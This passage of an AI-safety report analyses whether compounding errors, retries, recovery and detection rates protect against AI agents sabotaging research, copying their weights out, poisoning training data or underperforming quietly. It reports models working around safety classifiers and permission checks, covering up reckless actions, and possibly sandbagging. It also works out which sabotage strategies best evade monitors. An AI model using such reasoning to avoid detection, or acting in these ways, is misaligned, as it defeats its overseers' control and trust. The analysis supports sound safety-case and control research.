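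Where no such tool exists, a second agent can check the work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divided long computer tasks among three copies of a model. One chose the next subtask, another carried it out, and a third inspected the result but could not change anything. The inspector did not see the second copy's reasoning, so it had to look at the files and screens itself. Only facts it had confirmed went into the shared record of progress.

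| Model and benchmark | Ordinary scaffold | With independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus, OSWorld 2.0 | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, part of OSWorld 2.0 | 20.0% | 34.3% |

On WeaveBench the failure rate fell from 48% to 19%. Some of that drop may come from preventing errors rather than recovering from them, because the new scaffold also started each subtask with a fresh context. Still, Ma and colleagues used the same model for all three roles, so the gains did not come from a more capable inspector. The result fits the failures that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied. They judged that in 74% of the runs, an independent checker could have caught the error by reading the evidence the agents had ignored.

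For a saboteur, the signal would be good for some steps and missing for others. An agent that alters a training program can run it and see whether it works, using the same tools that help it with honest programming. No test would tell it whether a change to a dataset will have the intended effect on a model that someone trains next month, or whether a colleague has become suspicious. (How being watched affects recovery is a matter for the next section.)

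### A way back

Recovery also needs actions the agent can undo. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a scaffold that saves the agent's files and working context before each decision. A stuck agent can return to any saved point with a short note on what it has learned.

The test used 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements. After each submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had not met, and a run failed only if the agent missed the same requirement five times in a row. With this feedback and an ordinary scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max completed 73% of the assignments, GPT-5.4 62%, GPT-5.4 mini 34%, and Kimi K2.5 28%.

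Zhuang and colleagues then compared ways of responding to a failed submission, using GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Agents that carried on from their current state soon stopped making progress. Those that could return to a saved point kept improving for longer and ended with the highest success rates, ahead of those that started over. An agent may have built so much on an error before learning of it that patching the result no longer works.

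Being able to go back is of little use to an agent that doesn't know when to do it. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back to Move Forward*, gave agents a rewind command in four simulated environments, including the games Minesweeper and Sokoban. It made little difference to agents without special training and sometimes lowered their scores. The researchers then trained an agent to judge when to rewind and to write down what it had learned from the abandoned attempt. On Minesweeper, this agent won 59% of games without rewinding, 64% when it could rewind, and 95% when it could make up to three attempts guided by its own notes.

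The rewind command that Zhuang and colleagues built restores files in the agent's workspace, but it cannot take back a message or a request to an outside service. Rewinding also fails if the error lies in the plan. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimated that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failures they studied. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the same mistake after going back.

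The compounding argument is strongest for sabotage with irreversible steps, because the agent can't go back and correct its errors. An agent can try ten versions of a file in its own workspace, but it can't unsend an unconvincing message. A developer could count the irreversible steps in each sabotage plan and measure how often the agent gets them wrong, leaving out any step it could redo without being noticed. The number of steps, *n*, would be smaller, but the measured error rate would be much closer to the rate of errors that make the sabotage fail.

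### Time to make the repair

The formula at the start of this section assumes that repairs take no extra steps, but they do, and those steps can go wrong too. Suppose the agent gets 5% of its steps wrong and can repair 90% of its errors, but each repair takes ten more steps. If the agent errs just as often during repairs, its chance of completing a 100-step plan falls from 61% to about 41%. That is still almost 70 times its chance with no recovery.

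A limit on the number of steps lowers the figure further, because some runs will end before the agent has finished its repairs, so a test with a tight limit can make an agent look less capable than it is. Zhuang and colleagues set no fixed limit on time or steps, and their results suggest that extra steps help only an agent that uses them well. GPT-5.4 needed about 50 recorded events per assignment, while Kimi K2.5 took more than 300 and succeeded less than half as often.

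### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with error correction, a fairly weak model completed more than a million steps in a row without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

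The system used separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position. The system kept making calls for a move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

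If a single call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer (the worst case for voting), the chance of completing *s* steps with a required lead of *k* votes is

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^s

For answers of normal length, about one call in a thousand was wrong. At that rate, a system without voting would have essentially no chance of completing the puzzle. A lead of two votes would raise the chance to 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. Voting with a lead of three cuts the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion, which has the same effect on P as a recovery rate of 99.9999%. Even if one call in ten were wrong, a lead of eight votes would give the system a more than 90% chance.

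*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes this system as applying the same principle as the paper's mathematical model of agents that check one another's work. The resemblance is loose, because voting makes a wrong step unlikely but doesn't prove that the chosen step is right.

The method depends on conditions that a saboteur would rarely have. Someone has to divide the task into tiny steps in advance, and here the researchers also supplied the strategy. The model has to give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one on every step. Errors also have to be largely independent between calls, because if every copy of the model misunderstands a step in the same way, the wrong answer wins the vote. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, some steps were still much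 harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

For voting to work, each piece being voted on also has to be short. A sample that covers many steps is right only if every step in it is right, so the number of calls needed grows exponentially with the length of the piece. This may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely increased the number of additions a model could do in one go.

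Much of the work in real sabotage would be deciding what to do, which this experiment left out. But the steps that follow once an agent has a plan could be well suited to voting. For 100 such steps, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes takes little more than 300 calls to a cheap model. A developer who cites the agent's error rate on these steps as evidence that it can't carry out sabotage would have to show that the agent could neither make those calls nor get much the same benefit by checking each step several times itself.

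### Measuring recovery for a safety case

Small errors in estimating *r* matter as much as small errors in estimating *e*. If a tester watches an agent make 100 errors and repair 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate runs from about 89% to 98%. For an agent that gets 5% of its steps wrong, the chance of completing a 100-step plan would be 57% at the lower limit and 92% at the upper limit. At that error rate, the tester would need about 2,000 steps to see 100 errors, and far more to learn how recovery differs between kinds of error.

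Planting errors, as Sah and colleagues did, is a quicker way to collect them, but it may overstate *r*. Li and Cai cite a benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, in which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from outside. For a safety case, overstating *r* is safer than understating it.

The larger gap is that the studies measuring recovery rates directly did not include Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra. They used Qwen3-8B, two small Llama models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, and none tested whether an agent could recover from errors in the middle of a sabotage plan.

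## Repeated attempts and the chance of being caught

An agent that can't repair an error within a run may still be able to start again. Even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts, unless overseers notice the failures and stop the agent. The protection overseers provide depends on how often they notice failures and how quickly they act.

### Many attempts

If an agent makes *K* independent attempts and each succeeds with probability *P*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

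1 − (1 − P)^K

If *P*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1%, the agent has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 10% in 100 and 63% in 1,000. To keep the total below 0.1% over 1,000 attempts, a developer would have to show that each attempt has less than a one-in-a-million chance of success.

If the product rule held, the chance of success would fall exponentially with the number of steps, so a plan would only have to be twice as long for its chance to drop from one in a thousand to one in a million. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, that would take 1,375 steps instead of 688.

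On the curves that fit METR's data better, a plan must be much longer to offset a thousand independent retries. On the Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6, the retries raise the required length from 46 to about 147 times the agent's 50% horizon. On the log-logistic curve with a slope of 1, they raise it from a thousand to a million times the horizon, which is about six thousand working years for an agent with a 12-hour horizon. If success falls that slowly, no realistic plan is long enough to offset the retries.

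### Attempts that fail for the same reason

Retries help less when attempts share a cause of failure. Suppose one plan in five works half the time, the other four never work, and the agent can't tell which one works. If it picks a plan at random, its first attempt has a 10% chance of success. Ten independent attempts at those odds would give it a 65% chance of at least one success, but ten attempts at the same plan give it only 20%, because four times out of five it has picked a plan that cannot work.

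Correlation between steps makes more runs succeed, because the failed steps cluster in a few runs. But when attempts are correlated, failures cluster on a few plans, and retrying those plans achieves little.

Wan and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 mini show this clustering. If every attempt at every task had independently had a 68.5% chance of passing, the model's average pass rate, it would have passed all five attempts on 15% of tasks and at least one on 99.7%. It actually passed all five on 42% of tasks and at least one on somewhat more than 85%. Retries therefore helped, but attempts at the same task tended to turn out the same way, as they did for GPT-5 in METR's tests.

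An agent that fails all eight of its test runs may still have a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and over 1,000 independent attempts it would then almost certainly succeed at least once.

An agent can also reduce the correlation by changing its plan after a failure, if it knows it failed. Separate copies of a model usually don't know what the others have tried, and may all make the same mistake. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that copies would struggle to share complex plans because they would have to use plain-text channels that staff or automatic monitors read. It thought that if a large piece of suspicious information spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, someone would probably notice.

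An agent can make some attempts without acting on them. For example, one of the very expensive scaffolds METR considered for Claude Opus 4 would take a vote over 1,000 samples, and the agent would act only on the winning answer. Wrong answers that lost the vote would only use up computing time. METR thought such scaffolds were impractical for sabotage, mainly because of their cost. A monitor with access to the discarded samples could also read them.

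### When being caught ends everything

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and overseers catch the agent with probability *c*, which ends its chances for good. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the agent tries again from the same position. Its chance of eventual success, *S*, is then

S = s + (1 − s − c) × S

which simplifies to

S = s / (s + c)

Failures that nobody notices drop out of the formula, because they only delay the outcome.

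Suppose overseers notice one failure in ten. If *s* is 0.1%, then *c* is just under 10%, and the agent eventually succeeds about 1% of the time. Without detection, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If *s* is 5% instead, *c* is 9.5% and the agent eventually succeeds about 34% of the time.

| Success per attempt | 1% of failures noticed | 10% noticed | 50% noticed | 90% noticed |
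|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 96% | 71% | 33% | 22% |

Detection can't bring the agent's chance of eventual success below *s*, because the first attempt may succeed. To keep that chance at or below 0.1%, overseers must catch the agent at least 999 times as often as it succeeds. Catching one attempt in ten is enough for an agent that succeeds on 0.01% of attempts, but if it succeeds on 0.1%, overseers would have to catch every failure.

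Because only the ratio of *s* to *c* matters, a patient saboteur may do better with attempts that rarely work if they are also rarely caught. An agent that repeats an attempt with a 5% chance of success and a 50% chance of being caught eventually succeeds 9% of the time. If both chances are 0.5%, it eventually succeeds 50% of the time, although it needs about a hundred attempts on average before it either succeeds or is caught. A developer who measures only how often individual attempts succeed would wrongly rank the first strategy as more dangerous.

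### Repairing errors while someone is watching

Detection also weakens the objection from recovery, because an agent that repairs an error can still be caught making it. If overseers notice each error with probability *d*, and noticing one ends the attempt, the chance of completing *n* steps becomes

P = (1 − e(1 − r(1 − d)))^n

An agent that gets 5% of its steps wrong and repairs 90% of its errors completes a 100-step plan 61% of the time when nobody is watching. If overseers notice one error in ten, the completion rate falls to 38%. Even an agent that repaired every error would complete only 61% of plans under the same oversight.

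Monitoring may also lower an agent's recovery rate. In February, Anthropic expected Opus 4.6 to be much worse at reasoning about sabotage than at most other complex work, where it could think in writing and openly develop a strategy by trial and error. Anthropic later conceded that Claude Mythos Preview might manage every task if it could "fail and iterate" unmonitored, so the same argument could still apply when that model is monitored.

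But *d* covers only errors that give the agent away. A program that crashes during ordinary engineering work attracts no suspicion, even if the agent was writing it for a harmful purpose.

### The argument from visible failure

Anthropic has relied on detection since its first sabotage report, the pilot. It wrote there that if Opus 4 attempted complex sabotage, the model would "fail visibly often enough for us to notice". Staff would see a general tendency and revise their assessment. In many cases, the model would also fail often enough along a single pathway for staff to add safeguards against that pathway.

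According to the report on Opus 4.6, the model would have to avoid making easily detected execution errors, revealing its plan in its written reasoning, and misjudging how closely a given setting was monitored. Anthropic thought the model's limited abilities made it unlikely to avoid all three reliably.

This is a better argument than the simple product rule, since it allows for retries and gives a reason they would fail. It also depends on the agent's reliability in two ways, because a more capable agent succeeds more often and its failures may be harder to notice. If its success rate per attempt rises from 0.1% to 5% while the share of failures noticed falls from 50% to 10%, its chance of succeeding before being caught rises from 0.2% to 34%.

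The company's threshold for acting matters too. Anthropic said that "just a handful of unambiguous detected sabotage attempts" could lead it to take countermeasures. If the agent can carry on until overseers have caught it *m* times, its chance of succeeding first is

S = 1 − (c / (s + c))^m

Suppose a handful means five detected failures and overseers notice one failure in ten. An agent that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts then has about a 5% chance of succeeding before overseers respond, compared with 1% if they respond to the first detection. For an agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts, the chance rises from 34% to 88%. Anthropic did not commit to waiting for five detections, and a sufficiently alarming attempt might prompt a response on its own. But a safety case that relies on this argument should specify how many detections would trigger a response.

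### Scores on hidden side tasks

SHADE-Arena, which gives agents secret side tasks, comes closest to measuring *s* directly. A second model reads the record and rates how suspicious it is. When Anthropic tested 14 models in 2025, none succeeded more than 30% of the time, and most succeeded less than 10%.

| Model | Test and conditions | Side task completed undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SHADE-Arena, monitor sees reasoning | 18% |
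| Claude Opus 4.6 | SHADE-Arena, no written reasoning | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | SHADE-Arena, only runs with long reasoning | about 3.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | SHADE-Arena, monitor sees reasoning | 16–17% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | SHADE-Arena, reasoning hidden from monitor | about 25% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | LinuxArena, with extended reasoning | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | LinuxArena, without extended reasoning | 22% |

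Anthropic took the 18% to mean that a version of Opus 4.6 with a real hidden goal and similar skill would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". That follows if the model has to act on its goal many times. At 18% per task, its chance of completing five independent tasks without being detected is about 0.02%. But if a single success is enough, 18% is high, and three independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 45% unless someone stopped the model after a failure.

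Anthropic called this weak evidence because it had no human scores for comparison, no clear threshold for concern, and had not trained the model for the task. METR added that Anthropic had told it privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performs worse than reported. But METR also expected that extra training could raise the scores.

The figure for Mythos Preview is narrower because it covers only runs in which the model reasoned at length. Earlier models had scored about 0% on such runs. In the pilot, Anthropic found that Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task when extended reasoning was on, which exposed its attempts. Mythos Preview sometimes reasoned at length and did not mention it.

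Anthropic still considered 3.8% low, and its attempts to elicit a higher score made little difference. A version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse, which suggests that reluctance to cause harm did not explain the low score. Anthropic could not rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming for some other reason. In a separate test, no recent model could reliably keep a password secret when an investigator tried to extract it over long conversations.

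The newest scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Anthropic upgraded the monitor and searched for the instructions that made each model perform best. Mythos 5.1 matched Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena when the monitor could see its reasoning and did slightly worse when the monitor could not. On LinuxArena, where the agent works on a real computer system, Mythos 5.1 had the highest score of any model Anthropic had released. Most attempts on both tests still failed or were detected. Anthropic took the results, together with the model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor.

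In LinuxArena, Mythos 5.1 without extended reasoning completed the side task in about half of its attempts, but went undetected in only 22% of them. Its success rate would have been more than twice as high without the monitor.

A headline score such as 18% gives only *s*. The other 82% includes both attempts that the monitor flagged and attempts that failed without being flagged, which the formula treats differently. Eventual success would be 18% if the monitor had flagged all of that 82%, but 69% if it had flagged only a tenth of it. Developers could make these tests much more useful to a safety case by reporting the two kinds of failure separately.

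The tests also monitor every attempt, but real deployments don't. In February, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside users, beyond basic ways to report problems. Inside the company, its main automatic monitor for coding agents sampled at least a tenth of most users' prompts. Other safeguards, including code review and staff reports, could catch what it missed, but Anthropic had not tested its automatic monitors from end to end.

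### Sabotage or an ordinary bug?

A failed attempt counts towards *c* only if someone recognises it as sabotage. Some failures would be hard to explain away, such as an agent's attempt to copy a model's weights to an outside server. Others, such as a flawed experiment or a bug in a safety tool, would look like normal work because agents also produce them by accident.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors were not significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones, and fully identified a planted flaw only 17% of the time. The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32% of the flaws. The saboteur was a human expert who already knew the honest results, so an AI agent might be easier to catch. Neither figure directly estimates *c*, because the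 auditors examined finished sabotage. A failed attempt might leave more obvious traces, or it might do so little damage that nobody investigated.

False alarms make the problem worse. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if one project in a hundred were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of alarms would come from sabotaged projects. A company that withdrew a model after five such alarms would soon withdraw honest models too. To avoid that, it would have to wait for clearer evidence, as the word "unambiguous" in Anthropic's argument implies, and that lowers *c*.

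An agent's unreliability therefore both strengthens and weakens the argument from visible failure. The more often an agent fails, the more evidence it leaves. But if it also makes many innocent mistakes, staff get used to them and can more easily mistake a failed act of sabotage for another bug. Opus 4.6 sometimes deleted files by accident, so a deleted file was weak evidence of intent to harm.

Written reasoning can settle the question if it shows why the agent did something. Overseers can also examine the model instead of its work. Anthropic reported that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and accused neither of two harmless versions. This was an easy case because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, but it shows that a company might catch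 a saboteur without recognising any particular sabotage attempt.

### Would anyone respond?

Anthropic found that early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases seemed to cover them up. It responded by adding training that penalised such behaviour, and all the severe incidents it observed involved versions that predated some of its most effective changes. Anthropic also admitted that when it first deployed the model internally, it had not known how much risk the model posed.

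After the incidents in its hacking tests in the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Some environments were still paused when it described the changes. Anthropic also set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. These substantial steps give some reason to think the company would not ignore a serious warning. But Anthropic found the incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

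Anthropic has also detected misbehaviour without withdrawing the model. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Even a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost a thousand cases in every ten million responses. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own, which may well be right. Whether detection stops a saboteur therefore depends on people judging an agent's motives correctly, and a saboteur's failed attempts might look very similar to these cases.

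A correct judgement can also come too late. The formula for *S* assumes that attempts happen one at a time and that the first catch stops them all. Suppose copies of an agent make 100 attempts a day, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and the company takes three days to respond after the first catch. The copies make 300 more attempts in that time and have a 26% chance of at least one success, however good the monitoring is. Anthropic argued that most pathways to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible. If so, the company could still undo some successes, provided it found them.

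### Blind spots

An average detection rate can be misleading for the same reason as an average success rate. The auditors studied by Shenoy and colleagues often missed the same flaws. A single audit missed a given flaw completely 74% of the time, and each flaw went through between three and six audits. Every auditor missed 48% of the flaws, compared with the roughly 25% expected if the misses had been independent. Some flaws were hard for everyone to see, so more audits of the same kind would probably have helped less than one would expect from their number.

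Such blind spots matter more than the average detection rate when a saboteur can try repeatedly. Suppose overseers catch 20% of one kind of attempt and none of another, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. If the two kinds are equally common, the average detection rate is 10%, and the formula gives a 1% chance of eventual success. But over 1,000 attempts, a saboteur has a 63% chance of success if it uses only the second kind, and a 32% chance if it picks one kind at random and sticks to it.

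A developer who relies on detection therefore needs a detection rate for each kind of sabotage, and has to pay most attention to the lowest. Clymer and colleagues' standard for inability assumes no monitoring, so *c* is zero. The formula then gives an agent with unlimited independent attempts a 100% chance of eventual success for any *s* above zero. So against an agent that can keep retrying, the compounding argument works only as part of an argument about control.

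## Which kinds of sabotage need many steps

The compounding argument also requires sabotage to be a long chain in which each step depends on the ones before. Some sabotage has that form, but an agent could do other kinds of harm in a single act or through many small, independent acts. Even when sabotage does take a long chain of steps, compounding errors may offer little protection if most of the difficulty is in one or two of them.

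### A step has no natural size

Suppose an analyst divides a job into 10 steps and finds that an agent gets each one wrong 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the job 35% of the time. If another analyst divides the same job into 100 smaller steps, the agent's chance of completing it stays the same, so its error rate on each smaller step must be about 1%. Splitting every step into *m* equal parts multiplies *n* by *m* and divides *e* by roughly *m*, which leaves P unchanged.

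The estimate is wrong if the number of steps and the error rate per step come from different ways of dividing the task. An analyst who combined the 100 small steps with the 10% error rate would put the chance of success at 0.003%, about 13,000 times too low.

Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how easily this could happen. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to attack from beginning to end. The Last Ones range has 32 steps, while Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, has 7, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step range in six of ten attempts but the 7-step range in only three of ten.

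If every step were equally likely to fail, those results would imply an error rate of 1.6% per step on The Last Ones and 16% on Cooling Tower. At the lower rate, the model would complete Cooling Tower 89% of the time, and at the higher rate, it would complete The Last Ones 0.4% of the time. Ten attempts is a small sample, but even if the model were equally likely to complete both ranges, the implied error rates would differ more than fourfold because one range has 32 steps and the other has 7.

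A safety case that cites a number of steps therefore has to give an error rate measured on those same steps.

### How Anthropic rates its pathways

In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated eight pathways by how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest individual act would be (complexity). The ratings in the table are Anthropic's, and the last column is an interpretation of its descriptions.

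| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet underperformance on safety research | High | Low | Many small acts |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | A few decisive acts |
| Hidden weaknesses in code, left for future models | Low | High | A few decisive acts |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate | Many small acts |
| Copying itself out and operating independently | Low | High | A few decisive acts, then a long chain |
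| Running an unauthorised copy inside the company | Moderate | High | A long chain |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Mixed |
| Influencing decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Many small acts |

Neither rating measures the number of steps. A low-frequency pathway can still require many, because the agent may have to study a system, write code and test it to carry out a single harmful act. High frequency doesn't imply a long chain of steps, since the harmful acts may be unrelated.

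High frequency also helps Anthropic's case, because a model that misbehaved often, in unrelated situations, would need a consistent dangerous goal, and the company thought its tests would probably have revealed one. This evidence is about the model's goals rather than its abilities. Limits on ability help most when a pathway is highly complex. A pathway rated low on both frequency and complexity gets the least help from this general evidence, so the developer needs safeguards designed for it.

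All eight pathways also stop short of catastrophe. Anthropic chose intermediate outcomes, such as badly misdirected safety research, that could create the conditions for one later. A catastrophe would take further steps, but the model that began the sabotage wouldn't have to carry them out. If Opus 4.6 hid a weakness in the company's code, a more capable successor could find and exploit it. Applying the error rate of Opus 4.6 to the whole chain would then underestimate the chance of success.

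### Long dependent chains

The compounding argument fits best when a model tries to keep an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company. Anthropic sees a significant risk only if the copy can keep operating effectively, which would require it to work consistently without revealing itself. Meanwhile, the company would introduce new safeguards that the model could not have planned for. The chance of failure might therefore rise the longer the copy ran.

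A model that copied itself to an outside server would also have to complete a series of steps. It would have to set up the software to run itself, pay for or steal computing power, and stay hidden.

A model's attempt to copy its weights to another server and run there can do harm before it is complete. Anthropic points out that once the weights are on a less secure server, criminals may have a better chance of stealing them, even if the model never runs there. So even if compounding errors would stop the model at a later step, preventing theft depends on stopping it in the first few.

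### Single decisive acts

Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 pilot that its evidence about Claude Opus 4 gave "less reassurance against pathways to harm that could result from one-off actions". This is because P is 1 − *e* for a single step, so an agent that gets the act wrong 20% of the time succeeds 80% of the time. With three such steps, it still succeeds about half the time.

The pilot's clearest example was a leak of company secrets, the only pathway in either report that Anthropic rated low on both frequency and complexity. Opus 4 might have failed even at this, because agents of that generation often struggled with unfamiliar tools outside a single computer or codebase, but Anthropic considered this limitation only a weak obstacle.

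Anthropic had to rely more on evidence that the model would not try. In a small test, it let Opus 4 discover documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. The model leaked nothing in any of the 11 scenarios, each run ten times. Even if all 110 runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a leak rate of up to 2.7% in such situations. Runs of the same scenario are probably not independent, so the result is compatible with higher rates too.

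Other decisive acts are much harder. To mislead a research programme by tampering with a few experiments, an agent would have to find very important experiments where it is unlikely to be caught. Anthropic says it tries not to depend too heavily on any one result, and that it investigates a finding in more ways as it relies on that finding more. If so, an agent would have to corrupt several lines of evidence that agree.

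A developer can therefore make some kinds of sabotage take more steps. If an action requires two independent confirmations, an agent must succeed at least twice instead of once, and a mandatory code review adds another obstacle. The extra steps help most if they are hard in different ways, because if the same trick gets past every check, the plan is almost as likely to succeed as before.

Mistakes in how people set up a system can also leave a short route that nobody knows about. AISI described a frontier model that found a five-step route for an ordinary user of a shared computing system to reach other users' work and data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought routine review would probably have missed it. An agent that succeeds at each of five steps 90% of the time completes all five 59% of the time. An analyst who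 knew only about longer routes would have overestimated *n*.

### Many small acts

Quiet underperformance is different because one failed act doesn't undo the others. A model might write buggy code, report false data, pursue unpromising ideas or take needlessly long over an experiment. If one bug does no damage, the model can introduce another in the next task.

Suppose an agent attempts *N* independent acts, each works with probability *p*, and the sabotage needs at least *k* of them to work. The chance of success is

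P = Σ C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j), summed from j = k to j = N

C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* acts out of *N*. When *k* equals *N*, every act has to work, and the expression becomes the product rule. When *k* is 1, it becomes the formula for repeated attempts.

Sabotage that needs every act to work is far less likely to succeed than sabotage that needs only most of them to work. If each of 100 acts works 90% of the time, all of them work in only 0.003% of cases, but at least 80 work in 99.9% of cases. Even an agent whose acts each fail half the time has a 98% chance of getting at least 40 to work.

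So unreliability offers little protection against sabotage of this kind, apart from reducing the damage. Anthropic recognised this and relied mainly on its evidence that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to underperform on purpose. It also argued that people still took part in every critical area of its research, so selective underperformance would probably at most quadruple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard. In the pilot, Anthropic had put the limit at triple. It rated this human involvement as a moderate obstacle for Opus 4 but only a weak one for Opus 4.6, and expected it to weaken further as AI did more of the work.

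A model would still have to avoid underperforming so often or so badly that staff investigated. But each act can be simple enough that the model never needs to plan it in writing, so monitors would have no written reasoning to flag. Anthropic also doubted that it could detect this underperformance by looking for research areas where the model did unusually badly, because research areas differ so much in difficulty.

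The harm can also compound. Anthropic describes a model that subtly misrepresents research results over time until the company puts unwarranted trust in a safeguard, which the model later exploits.

Poisoning training data lies between a chain and a set of separate acts. The model has to insert enough bad examples to change its successor, so *k* is large, but it can still succeed if some of them have no effect. The examples must be subtle, however, and few enough not to prompt an investigation. If one obvious example leads staff to discard the whole dataset, the model needs every act to go right, as in a chain.

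### When many bad actions help the defender

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) also rely on sabotage requiring many bad actions, but they don't assume that the agent is clumsy. They imagine an AI agent doing research in an offline data centre. It works on a question for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre.

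The developer trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and the judging rewards honest answers. If the training works, only a small share ε of the agent's actions are bad. Buhl and colleagues argue that effective research sabotage would require at least *Z* bad actions, more than the agent could take before the reset. They assume each bad action does as much damage as possible, as if a perfectly competent adversary had chosen it.

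An agent that takes *n* actions, each with probability ε of being bad, takes *n*ε bad ones on average. With 1,000 actions and a bad-action rate of 0.1%, the average is one. If the bad actions are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%, and the chance of at least ten is about one in ten million. Sabotage that needs ten bad actions is therefore far less likely than sabotage that needs one, even if every bad action succeeds.

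Independence is again the weak point. A scheming agent might save its bad actions for runs where they would do the most harm. Without any assumption about dependence, Markov's inequality gives

P(at least Z bad actions) ≤ nε / Z

If a run averages one bad action and *Z* is ten, the limit is 10%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require the bad-action rate to fall to one in 100,000. That is demanding, but the limit falls as *Z* rises. By contrast, if the compounding argument doesn't assume independence, adding steps that are no harder than the existing ones doesn't lower its limit.

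Better training weakens the compounding argument, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes is more likely to complete a long sabotage plan. It strengthens the argument from debate, because the agent also takes fewer bad actions and so has fewer chances to commit sabotage. But Buhl and colleagues warn that an agent that improves during deployment may find actions that each do more harm, so that fewer are enough, which would weaken the argument from debate too.

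Buhl and colleagues list other ways the count could fail. An agent might make misleading statements that are technically true, or coordinate across runs despite the resets. They also leave open what should count as an "action" in the data centre, which is the same problem as choosing the size of a step. The argument also depends on the agent not having avoided well-rewarded strategies during training, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Buhl and colleagues do not think the argument is strong with current techniques, and they limit it to settings where a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster.

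### Bottleneck steps

A long chain of steps can be hard to complete mainly because a few steps are hard, rather than because of its length. Suppose a plan has 32 independent steps, and an agent succeeds 99.5% of the time at each of 30 steps but only 2% of the time at each of the other two. Its chance of completing the plan is about 0.03%, well below the 0.1% threshold.

If a new model never fails at the 30 easy steps, the chance of completing the whole chain rises only to 0.04%. If it instead succeeds at each of the two hard steps 80% of the time, the chance rises to 55%. Those two steps are bottlenecks, and a single improvement can remove both if they require the same skill.

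The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers look for bottlenecks when they consider how people might misuse a model for cyberattacks, so they can concentrate safeguards on the steps attackers find hardest. The same approach suits sabotage. Testing one hard step many times takes far fewer resources than testing a whole plan, and the result doesn't depend on whether failures at different steps are independent.

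The drawback is that the safety case then depends almost entirely on the bottleneck. Someone has to show that the agent cannot get around it, and test this again whenever the model or its tools improve. A developer who tracked only the average error rate or the number of steps completed could easily miss an improvement that let the agent get around the bottleneck.

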